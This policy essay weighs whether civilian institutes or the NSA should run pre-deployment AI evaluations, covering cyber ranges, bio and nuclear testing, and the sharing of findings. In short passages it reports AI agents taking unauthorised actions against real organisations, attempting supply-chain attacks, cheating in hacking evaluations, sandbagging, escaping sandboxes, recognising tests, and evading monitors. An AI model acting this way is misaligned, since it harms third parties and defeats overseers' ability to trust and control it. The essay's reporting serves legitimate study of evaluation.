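To test how well a model hacks, evaluators must understand how real networks fail and have a network the model can attack without hurting anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. A later version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also got through Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10.

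The institute had planted a route for the models to find on those ranges, but its hardest range, Zero Energy, has none. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Separate Windows directories control access to the company's corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, software that guards individual machines, and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

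The model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login. Its goal is to obtain the hash of the main administrator's password on the research side, a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received only this goal.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which the institute tested before its release, succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could still be as low as 78% at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/12)). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and one run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. Henry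 de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The institute also said that its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, so a civilian evaluator has backed the company's most serious hacking rating. OpenAI says a model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

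AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) acknowledges several limits to the test. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public can do with them. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. The range had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. The machines lacked the latest patches, and the builders had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it clashed with their simulation software. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the first stage of the attack.

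Closing these gaps doesn't require classified knowledge. A civilian evaluator can hire people to play the defenders, rent cloud services and fix the router. Most of the gaps made the test easier than a real attack, but the institute may also have underestimated the models, because it said better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

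CAISI's most detailed public work is on Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In April 2026 CAISI tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The hacking benchmark has 285 difficult challenges from a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%, according to CAISI (2026).

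To combine the benchmarks, CAISI adapted a method from exam marking called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). On CAISI's published scale, 200 more points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times higher (3^(460/200)). On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

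CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier. In DeepSeek's own tests, it had matched American models that were two months old. Unpublished tests account for part of the difference. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, but on three mathematics contests the two were within three points. A single ability score doesn't show that unevenness. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than CAISI found.

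CAISI's methods were careful. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. But its published tests are much less demanding than Zero Energy. None of the nine benchmarks involves an attack on a whole network, and the science questions measure reasoning, not knowledge of weapons. CAISI and UK AISI have since jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

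### What an intelligence agency could add to a hacking test

An intelligence agency can test a model against real targets. In August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited current and former officials who described tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. Such networks have defenders, unusual equipment and old mistakes that the designer of a test range might not think to include. Success against one would be better evidence of what a state could do with the model than success on any simulation, although such a test is hard to distinguish from an actual mission. The agencies also know domestic military networks in detail, and a civilian evaluator usually can't study those.

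Evaluators need less secret knowledge to judge what ordinary criminals could do with a model. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks that use AI, but said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. A tester could design a realistic criminal attack from that public account. Judging what a model would add to a foreign intelligence service's abilities is harder, because the service's existing tools are secret.

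Private companies can also test models on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a benchmark that asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite". The NSA's experts may be able to write even harder challenges, or get better results from the models on the existing ones.

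VandeHei argues that only the NSA could red-team the top models, citing the tens of thousands of people at its headquarters and tools that have long been highly classified. Most of those people presumably don't test AI, and the NSA doesn't publish results that anyone could compare with a civilian body's. His claim is about federal agencies, so Britain's results don't strictly contradict it, but they show that a well-funded civilian institute can test an unreleased frontier model against a hardened network.

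CAISI has published nothing comparable, perhaps because it can't afford to. The Institute for Progress put CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, including part of a temporary loan, and estimated that even a limited version of the unit would need $26 million a year. VandeHei may therefore be right about the United States in 2026, but the reason seems to be CAISI's budget more than secret skills. His argument is stronger for codebreaking, where the NSA has expertise that few other bodies can match.

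### Money and chips on classified networks

The NSA's spending on model testing is not public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA have spent billions on AI, but that total is a poor guide to the cost of evaluations because it includes weapons that need less human control as well as tests of military networks and nuclear codes.

In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is 600 times CAISI's annual funding. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was moving another $800 million from other programmes to buy computing capacity sooner. The agencies wanted the chips for espionage as well as testing, so the two budgets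 don't pay for the same things.

A shortage of chips on classified networks has made it harder for the NSA to test the newest models. The latest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require a lot of power and special liquid cooling. The classified networks did not have enough of them, so the NSA, the CIA and other agencies could not test or use the models there. New money could not fix the problem quickly, because classified data centres are physically separate from commercial ones and have stricter security rules. The agencies could work on unclassified networks instead, but they would risk exposing secrets. CAISI, meanwhile, ran its DeepSeek tests in April on a commercial cloud that already had Blackwell-generation chips.

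The NSA could use Mythos because that model also runs on older chips, and the White House chief of staff had given the agency permission despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA at the time. In August Defense One reported that GPT-5.6 had become available to federal customers through OpenAI's approved enterprise service, but this happened after the model's public release, too late for pre-deployment evaluation.

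A classified test is most useful when the model can run on the same network as the secrets. Otherwise, testers have to remove the secrets from their tasks, which leaves them with roughly the test a civilian body could run. But a hacking evaluation doesn't need many chips. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000 in total, so a small number of the right chips on a classified network would allow a lot of testing.

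One clear advantage of testing dangerous models on classified networks is that these networks never connect to the public internet. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. On an isolated network, the agents could not have reached anyone. But a civilian evaluator can also disconnect its test machines from the internet, and the institute has since changed its security arrangements.

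### Biological and chemical weapons

To test biological risk, an evaluator has to know where people fail when they try to make a pathogen or toxin, and has to tell good advice from plausible nonsense. Most of the underlying science is in journals and textbooks, but practical skill is harder to acquire. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists and plenty of money, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed. A university scientist who does this kind of laboratory work may therefore judge a model's advice better than an intelligence officer.

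Some government secrets could help evaluators. Defence laboratories such as Britain's Dstl know about past weapons programmes and current defences, which could help testers mark a model's answers. Intelligence agencies know something about which groups are trying to get such weapons, which could help testers decide which abilities to test first. No public study appears to compare a biological test written with classified help to one written without it, so any estimate of the benefit is a guess.

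Civilian testers have done a lot of research without relying on intelligence agencies. The AI Security Institute has studied models' chemical, biological and hacking abilities. In October 2026 it published a study of whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information about them, which matters because developers restrict access to some of those tools. Another study found that filtering dangerous material out of a protein model's training data worked well as a safeguard, but that the effect might not survive further training. CAISSI's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, came from a private company.

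Some test material could guide an amateur even if every fact in it is public, so an evaluator needs vetted staff and secure computers for the most sensitive biological tests. A civilian agency can get these much more easily than it can get the authority and sources of an intelligence service.

### Nuclear weapons

Classified knowledge matters most for nuclear risk, because testers need it to judge a model's answers. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to classified information to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design, but weapons scientists had to confirm that it was credible. Similarly, a civilian evaluator can write questions for a model about published physics but can't tell whether a detailed answer would work.

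The people who can judge whether a model's answer about nuclear bomb design is correct work mainly in the US Energy Department's laboratories and at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Intelligence agencies know which countries are seeking nuclear weapons, but the NSA has no special ability to judge a bomb design. A small group would need enriched uranium or plutonium as well as a design, and no chatbot can provide those materials, so a good answer from a model adds less danger than it might in biology.

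### Loss of human control

Evaluators testing for loss of control have to find out whether a model could copy itself, escape from its computers or deceive the people supervising it, and whether it would try. Governments hold few secrets on this subject, so evaluators need technical staff and access to the developer's records more than they need classified intelligence.

UK AISI has published research on most of these questions. RepliBench measures the abilities a model would need to copy itself, and SandboxEscapeBench tests whether agents can break out of the software containers meant to confine them. The institute has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. One of its teams attacks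 the systems AI companies use to monitor their models, to see whether a misbehaving model could get past them.

An intelligence agency could help judge whether a model could hack its way out, and it could share its experience of catching spies. Its security staff watch colleagues who have legitimate access, which is similar to watching an AI agent that works inside a company's systems. The agency could help in both ways without running the test, and UK AISI's own hacking specialists already study model escape.

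A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which makes this kind of testing difficult. UK AISI found that an agent confined to one of its test environments could work out the institute's name, identify the person running the test and reconstruct part of the institute's research history. Moving the test to a classified building would not remove this problem, because the model could also notice whatever was unusual about the new environment.

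### Who will take the job

Security clearances shrink the pool of possible testers. In the United States, normally only citizens can get one, and the NSA hires only citizens and gives applicants a polygraph test. Many researchers at American AI companies come from abroad. CAISI has a similar problem because most federal jobs go to citizens, although NIST has long hosted foreign scientists as guest researchers. Civilian and intelligence bodies differ more on citizenship in Britain, where the civil service employs many Commonwealth citizens but GCHQ requires British citizenship.

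Clearance delays matter more because AI advances so quickly. A researcher who applied in April 2026, when Mythos Preview first completed UK AISI's small practice network, could easily still have been waiting in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest one. Evaluators can reduce the delay by hiring people who already have clearances, but few such people have trained or tested frontier models.

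Neither civilian agencies nor defence and intelligence bodies can match the pay at AI companies. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000. UK AISI's top salary below senior leadership is roughly similar, yet many of its staff turned down far larger offers to work there. This is good evidence that a civilian evaluator can attract strong researchers if it offers important work and access to unreleased models. There is no comparable public evidence about the NSA's AI testers.

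The NSA can offer recruits things a civilian agency can't, such as the chance to attack real systems legally. That probably appeals more to hackers than to machine-learning researchers, who often care about publishing their work. Some researchers also object to military uses of AI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Google has since returned to defence work, so the objection may be weaker now. If a civilian agency led the testing, it could avoid much of this recruitment problem by keeping most jobs open to people without clearances and borrowing a few cleared experts.

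### What a civilian evaluator would have to borrow

| What the test asks | Secret knowledge that it depends on | What a civilian evaluator could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model break into a well-protected company? | Very little | A review of the test's design |
| Could it break into a particular military or foreign network? | Details of that network and its defences | The result of a test that the security agency runs |
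| What would it add to a particular state's hacking? | Intelligence on the state's existing tools | A cleared analyst to help choose the tasks |
| Could it help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon? | Some, mainly from defence laboratories | Scientists to write questions and mark answers |
| Would its advice on building a nuclear weapon work? | Nearly all of what the marker needs | A verdict from a nuclear weapons laboratory |
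| Would it escape or deceive its operators? | Very little that a government holds | Occasional advice on containment and monitoring |

The NCSC's review of Zero Energy is the best public example of a light form of borrowing expertise. The agency commented on the design, and UK AISI could still publish how the test worked and what it found. The NCSC then issued its own warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Secondees can help more, because they can explain which tasks are realistic while the evaluator is writing them. But their knowledge goes out of date as attackers change their methods, so the evaluator needs to replace them regularly. In 2024 the British and American institutes signed an agreement that lets them exchange experts in a similar way.

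Borrowing a secret test is harder. A security agency could run the model on its own tasks and give the civilian evaluator only a score, but the score could be misleading if the model cheated. UK AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. If the logs are also secret, the civilian evaluator needs a few cleared staff to read them, or it has to take the score on trust. Civilian testers who are good at elicitation could also spend a few weeks inside the security agency and run the model there. None of these arrangements helps if the classified network doesn't have the chips to run a new model.

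## Does placement change what findings and access are used for?

Critics of NSA testing fear that the agency will use safety tests to help it break into foreign networks. It could use the findings, such as an unpatched software flaw, or the model itself. But the NSA can also get models in other ways, such as by buying them. Anyone who blames testing for a hacking operation therefore has to show that the flaw or the model came from a test.

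### One evaluation in three places

Suppose a developer lends the government an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, for the month before launch. At first, the model fails to take over a simulated company network. The testers spend two weeks writing better instructions and building tools for it, and it then succeeds in eight attempts out of ten. In the process, it finds an unknown flaw in a brand of firewall used by thousands of companies and probably a few foreign ministries.

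The table shows who would probably hold each of the five outputs if CAISI, the NSA or UK AISI ran this evaluation, and what would hinder their operational use. Some entries are inferences, because none of the three publishes full rules for handling what its tests produce.

| Output | CAISI | NSA | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | CAISI, the White House and the developer. Hackers gain little from it | The NSA, and the developer if the agency chooses to share. Hackers gain little from it | The institute, the developer, other departments and often the public. Hackers gain little from it |
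| Test tasks | CAISI and any agencies that helped. A simulated network is of little use in a mission | The NSA and the agencies that help build the benchmark. Secrecy keeps out outsiders, not the NSA's own hackers | The institute, its contractors and perhaps the NCSC. A simulated network is of little use in a mission |
| Elicitation methods | CAISI and any borrowed experts. No published rule stops the experts from reusing them | The NSA. Only internal rules | The institute and any secondees. No published rule stops the secondees from reusing them |
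| The firewall flaw | CAISI, then the firewall's maker. CAISI has no hacking mission | The NSA. A government board that weighs disclosure | The institute, then the maker or the NCSC. GCHQ's own disclosure process, if the flaw gets that far |
| Access to the model | CAISI. The unpublished terms of its agreement with the developer | The NSA. Whatever the secret framework requires about "use" | The institute, and possibly British intelligence. The unpublished terms of its access agreement |

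The placements differ most over the firewall flaw, because an NSA tester may have colleagues who are trying to get into one of those foreign ministries. Since 2017 the United States has had a published policy for such cases, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Agencies bring newly discovered flaws to a board, which decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for use. The Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the CIA have seats, and the NSA runs the secretariat. The policy covers the whole government, so a flaw CAISI found could in principle go to the board, but agencies that plan to disclose a flaw quickly can generally skip the process. In Britain, GCHQ runs a similar process.

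Outsiders can't judge how well the American board works because it decides in secret, but they have seen what can happen when an agency doesn't disclose a flaw. The NSA reportedly exploited a weakness in Windows for about five years and warned Microsoft only after hackers had stolen the NSA's attack code. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used that code to disable computers in British hospitals and many other places.

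The AI Security Center's place on the NSA's cybersecurity side gives less protection than it seems to against its findings and access being used for intelligence collection or attack. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports that David Imbordino, who heads that side, runs a directorate that works on both intelligence collection and cyberdefence. The NSA's director also commands U.S. Cyber Command, which plans to use AI in both attack and defence. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) quotes the command's chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, as saying the point of the military is "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous". Novotny ruled out letting such tools run without a human in control. He also wants operators to be able to switch between models from any vendor, even a Chinese one, so the command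 doesn't depend on evaluations for its supply of models.

A civilian evaluation can end up much like the NSA version. If CAISI had to run the firewall test in an NSA building with NSA experts, those experts would learn about the flaw and the methods the same day CAISI did. But CAISI could still report the flaw to the maker before anyone asked it to wait. The same is true of UK AISI when it works with GCHQ's experts.

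### How the NSA got Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic named only 12 of them. A source told Axios that the NSA was one of the unnamed organisations, although the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, was trying to make its suppliers stop using Anthropic.

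The NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive operations, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help with the offensive work. Two people told the newspaper that the model would be useful for infiltrating networks in countries such as China or Iran. Paganini (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* that it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted and set up the model.

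The fullest account is a New York Times article from August, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Officials told the Times that the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the defences of American military networks and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

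Much of the work was defensive. Senior NSA officials argued that patching the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. Senator Warner's remark about how quickly Mythos got into classified systems probably refers to this work. An American official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood the NSA's director and that the agency had been red-teaming its internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

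The NSA does not seem to have got Mythos through a government evaluation. The same official said that the red teams' authority to use it came from Glasswing and that they had since lost it. The New York Times reported in May that a separate NSA contract was close to completion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, the contract reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and apparently left out the phrase "any lawful use", over which Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon had broken down. It also seems unlikely that the access came from testing because the NSA was already using Mythos in April, before Executive Order 14409 gave it a part in pre-release testing in June.

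The Mythos case is therefore evidence of one agency doing two jobs, not of a leak from testing. Nobody has reported that any of the access came through CAISI, which also had the model, but some might have, since most of the accounts come from anonymous officials and the contract is not public.

Critics can still cite the case as an argument against NSA testing. The agency already has people working on getting a frontier model into foreign networks, and as an evaluator it would receive the next model before the public did, with its safeguards off. If one of its experiments with Mythos gets into a Russian military network, the NSA also gains access to that network.

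CISA, whose job is cyber defence, had no access to Mythos in April, and CAISI's access did not help it. Axios reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials trying to get the model for more civilian agencies. UK AISI's access did help an intelligence service, so the only publicly reported case of access passing from an evaluator to a spy agency involves a civilian evaluator.

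In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, asked for access to every model and said the agency would "take advantage of that". His audience could take this to mean that the NSA wanted to test the models or to use them itself. Defense One noted that Kosiba did not disclose whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased system.

### The June memorandum

Three days after signing the testing order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their buying rules so that staff could get the best models from several vendors and keep up with what the public can use.

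With that order, the NSA doesn't need evaluations to acquire models after release, and it has less reason to misuse them. But an agency with both jobs would see a model that hacks unusually well as both a danger to report and a tool to acquire. Several parts of the memorandum bring the two jobs closer together.

- The AI Security Center's partnerships with companies may include help with vetting staff as well as joint red-team exercises, so the same NSA unit could be a developer's adviser and tester.
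- The NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence are to write standard methods for testing AI that national security agencies use.
- The defence, energy and intelligence chiefs are to set up exchanges through which agencies share models and data across separate secure networks. No clause keeps out models that a developer supplied only for testing.
- Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade a model that their staff rely on, or prevent its use. This weakens the strongest control that a developer has, which is to switch off a customer who breaks the terms.

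The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency that wanted to keep using a barred company's model would therefore have a reason to call the work testing. There is no public evidence that any agency has done so.

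The memorandum still forbids unauthorised surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech, and it makes agency heads responsible for compliance. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as "lip service". Even strict compliance would not stop the NSA from taking a model it received for testing and using it against a foreign network, because the rules protect Americans.

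NSPM-11 also rescinded Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which had divided testing between NIST, the NSA and the Energy Department. Since then, no published presidential document has given CAISI the leading role.

### The codebreaking discoveries

The encryption weaknesses that came to light in late 2026 are a better test of how an agency uses findings, because they came out of pre-deployment evaluation. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found them separately while testing unreleased models, according to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did the testing themselves but then took the results to the government, as they might with any dangerous finding.

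Anthropic stopped the work in October and Google in November after the administration asked for a pause, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). OpenAI also paused.

On 2 December the NSA published its warning, urging those who run national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics, and to build systems that let them easily replace one algorithm with another (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency acknowledged that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use (gHale 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, then lost more than 20% of its value. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch to post-quantum encryption by several years, to the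 first half of 2027.

A codebreaking agency can lose intelligence by issuing such a warning. Weak encryption can help it read intercepted messages, including old ones it has stored, and a public warning gives its targets reason to change their codes. The NSA warned the public anyway, which is evidence that an agency with both missions can put defence first.

But the NSA had unusually strong reasons to do so. Three companies knew about the progress, Chinese laboratories might have made the same discoveries, American agencies and banks relied on the same codes, and replacement standards already existed. None of these conditions would necessarily apply to a flaw in one firewall that only the NSA knows about. Nobody outside the government knows whether the agency used the weaknesses for spying before December. The delay could also have been defensive, because a warning without a plan might have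 helped attackers more than anyone else.

The NSA is considering rules that would give it a larger role. It may ask for a "first look" at any significant codebreaking result that companies achieve with AI, require security clearances for sensitive work, and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has historically policed the spread of American encryption technology, so the NSA could take over part of another civilian job.

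A first look would let the agency know about a weakness before the people who depend on the code. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, as saying that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". That suspicion has a precedent. In 2006 NIST, the civilian agency that houses CAISI, published a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. A year later researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output, and encryption is worthless if an attacker can predict its random numbers. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked NSA documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so.

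The pause also has drawbacks for defenders. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives people time to act, and their statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. One source for the Reuters report said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

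Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role and called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the state has such a strong interest in it. His argument has some force, because a weakness in the mathematics behind a code can't be patched and organisations may need years to replace their encryption. A stolen codebreaking method would therefore do more lasting damage than a stolen software flaw of the ordinary kind. That justifies keeping the method secret for a time, but the body that receives it doesn't have to be one that reads other people's messages. The companies had also told CAISI, and CISA published the government's joint call to change codes.

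### Spying through the weapons inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created an inspection body, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Like a small civilian evaluator, UNSCOM needed secret information and had little money. One participant recalled in a UN oral history that governments supplied and paid its professional staff, while UN funds covered only the support staff. Governments also lent equipment, including American laboratory instruments, British computers and German helicopters.

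The Iraqi security services that hid weapons also protected President Saddam Hussein. At UNSCOM's request, the United States provided reconnaissance photographs and installed equipment to intercept the services' coded radio messages. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the interception continued intermittently for nearly three years. American officials gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the portions of the messages about weapons and kept the rest. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* relayed reports that the intercepted information helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

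The government had a defence for that operation, because UN resolutions called for member states to help with intelligence and the same messages concerned both weapons and the regime. It had no such defence for another operation in 1996, when American technicians installed equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters and hid antennas in the equipment to pick up the Iraqi army's microwave links. According to the newspaper report summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the intercepted messages had nothing to do with its mandate.

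Scott Ritter, a former inspector, wrote that the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams from 1992 and had helped to plan some of the largest inspections (Shenon, 1999, *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years*). An American spokesman told CBS News that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used in efforts to change the Iraqi regime. Ritter had fallen out with the Clinton administration, so his account needs more caution than reports of the operations that officials confirmed.

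Arms Control Today judged that the revelations of spying might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and Russia called for its abolition. Butler and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, worried that the charges would make future arms control agreements harder to verify. Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, before the main reports appeared, so the spying does not by itself explain why the inspections ended, but it did make them harder to restart. According to the Acronym Institute, the inspectors left in December 1998 and came back in November 2002. In the meantime, outsiders had no good way to check whether Iraq was rebuilding its weapons, and the suspicion that it was doing so became the main argument for the 2003 invasion.

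In March 1999, a UN panel recommended that weapons inspectors in Iraq be UN employees wherever possible. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM as the inspection body, followed this advice, and the UN paid its staff out of Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, took only a quarter of his 270 staff from UNSCOM. The Mail & Guardian reported that he recruited from 44 countries and that 27 of the staff were American. Blix promised to dismiss anyone caught spying. UNMOVIC still accepted intelligence from governments, but Blix didn't want it to give them any in return.

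UNSCOM was a United Nations body throughout, but it was used for spying through borrowed staff and equipment. CAISI faces the same risk when it needs another agency's secure room. UNMOVIC's remedy would also suit an AI evaluator, which would employ its testers directly, own its equipment, and accept intelligence without giving findings in return.

The comparison has limits. Iraq was an adversary, and UNSCOM gave American spies rare access to the country. The NSA has little reason to spy on an American developer whose model it can buy. The parallel is closer for a foreign company, which might worry that a test in Washington would expose its model and methods to American intelligence. AI developers also take part voluntarily and can withdraw at the first sign of misuse, whereas Iraq could not refuse inspections without breaking UN resolutions.

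### The case for using the findings against adversaries

Some officials would consider operational use a benefit. A senior official who had recently left the government told The New York Times that cutting the NSA off from Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Chinese hackers had already got into American communications, water and power networks in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns. American experts estimated in August that China was perhaps six months or less behind in the most advanced models. If Chinese agencies will soon have tools like Mythos, keeping the NSA's best testers away from its hackers would give up an advantage that might not last. Breaking into an attacker's network can also reveal an attack before it happens.

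The argument is strongest in the weeks before a model's release. In the imagined evaluation, the firewall flaw would be most valuable to the NSA while nobody else had the model. After the launch, the firewall's maker could use the same model to find and fix the flaw. An agency that tested the model for a month could therefore collect such flaws before software makers could use the model to find them. For anyone who wants the NSA to have the best weapons, this is the main advantage of combining testing with operations.

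Using test access for intelligence operations would mainly harm the testing. Under a contract, a developer knows it is supplying an intelligence agency and can negotiate terms, as Anthropic reportedly did over Americans' data. If submitting a model for testing could lead to the same uses without those terms, a developer that objected to some military uses would have a reason to submit its model late or submit a weaker version. Someone who favours hacking with frontier models should still prefer that the NSA buy them openly, so that developers keep submitting models for testing.

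This reply is weaker for developers that don't mind the NSA using a model a few weeks early, which may include Google and OpenAI, since both have agreed to work on classified networks. But the firewall's maker and its American customers have not agreed to anything. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret to get into a foreign ministry, both remain exposed to any criminal or foreign agency that also finds it. That risk is much smaller when only the target uses the flawed software, so a sensible rule would treat the two cases differently.

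### What placement adds when agencies share results anyway

Civilian testing would not stop the NSA from using frontier models to hack, because the agency has its own contracts and a presidential order to adopt the models. A civilian evaluator can affect how the flaws found in testing, the elicitation methods and the weeks of access before release are used. If it shares these with defence or intelligence bodies, how much difference civilian placement still makes depends on which of the three is shared.

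A civilian agency can share security flaws with the NSA and still keep most of the defensive benefit of its testing, because who hears first matters more than whether the NSA hears at all. If CAISI tells a firewall's maker about a flaw on Monday and the NSA on Tuesday, the maker has already begun to fix it when the NSA hears. The NSA could still use the flaw against targets that are slow to install the patch, but that opportunity shrinks every week. If the NSA finds the flaw first, the government's review board may spend weeks deciding whether to disclose it, or may decide to keep it secret.

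Unlike vulnerabilities, elicitation methods can't be patched. A borrowed expert who learns how to get a model past its refusals, or how to build the tools that make it hack well, can use that knowledge in their next job. If a civilian evaluator shares its methods freely with the NSA, its placement does almost nothing to change how those methods are used.

A civilian evaluator with access to an unreleased model can refuse to pass that access on, and its agreement with the developer may require it to refuse. But the British case suggests that an intelligence service can get access anyway. Requiring the developer's consent before access is shared would probably protect the model better than any choice of department.

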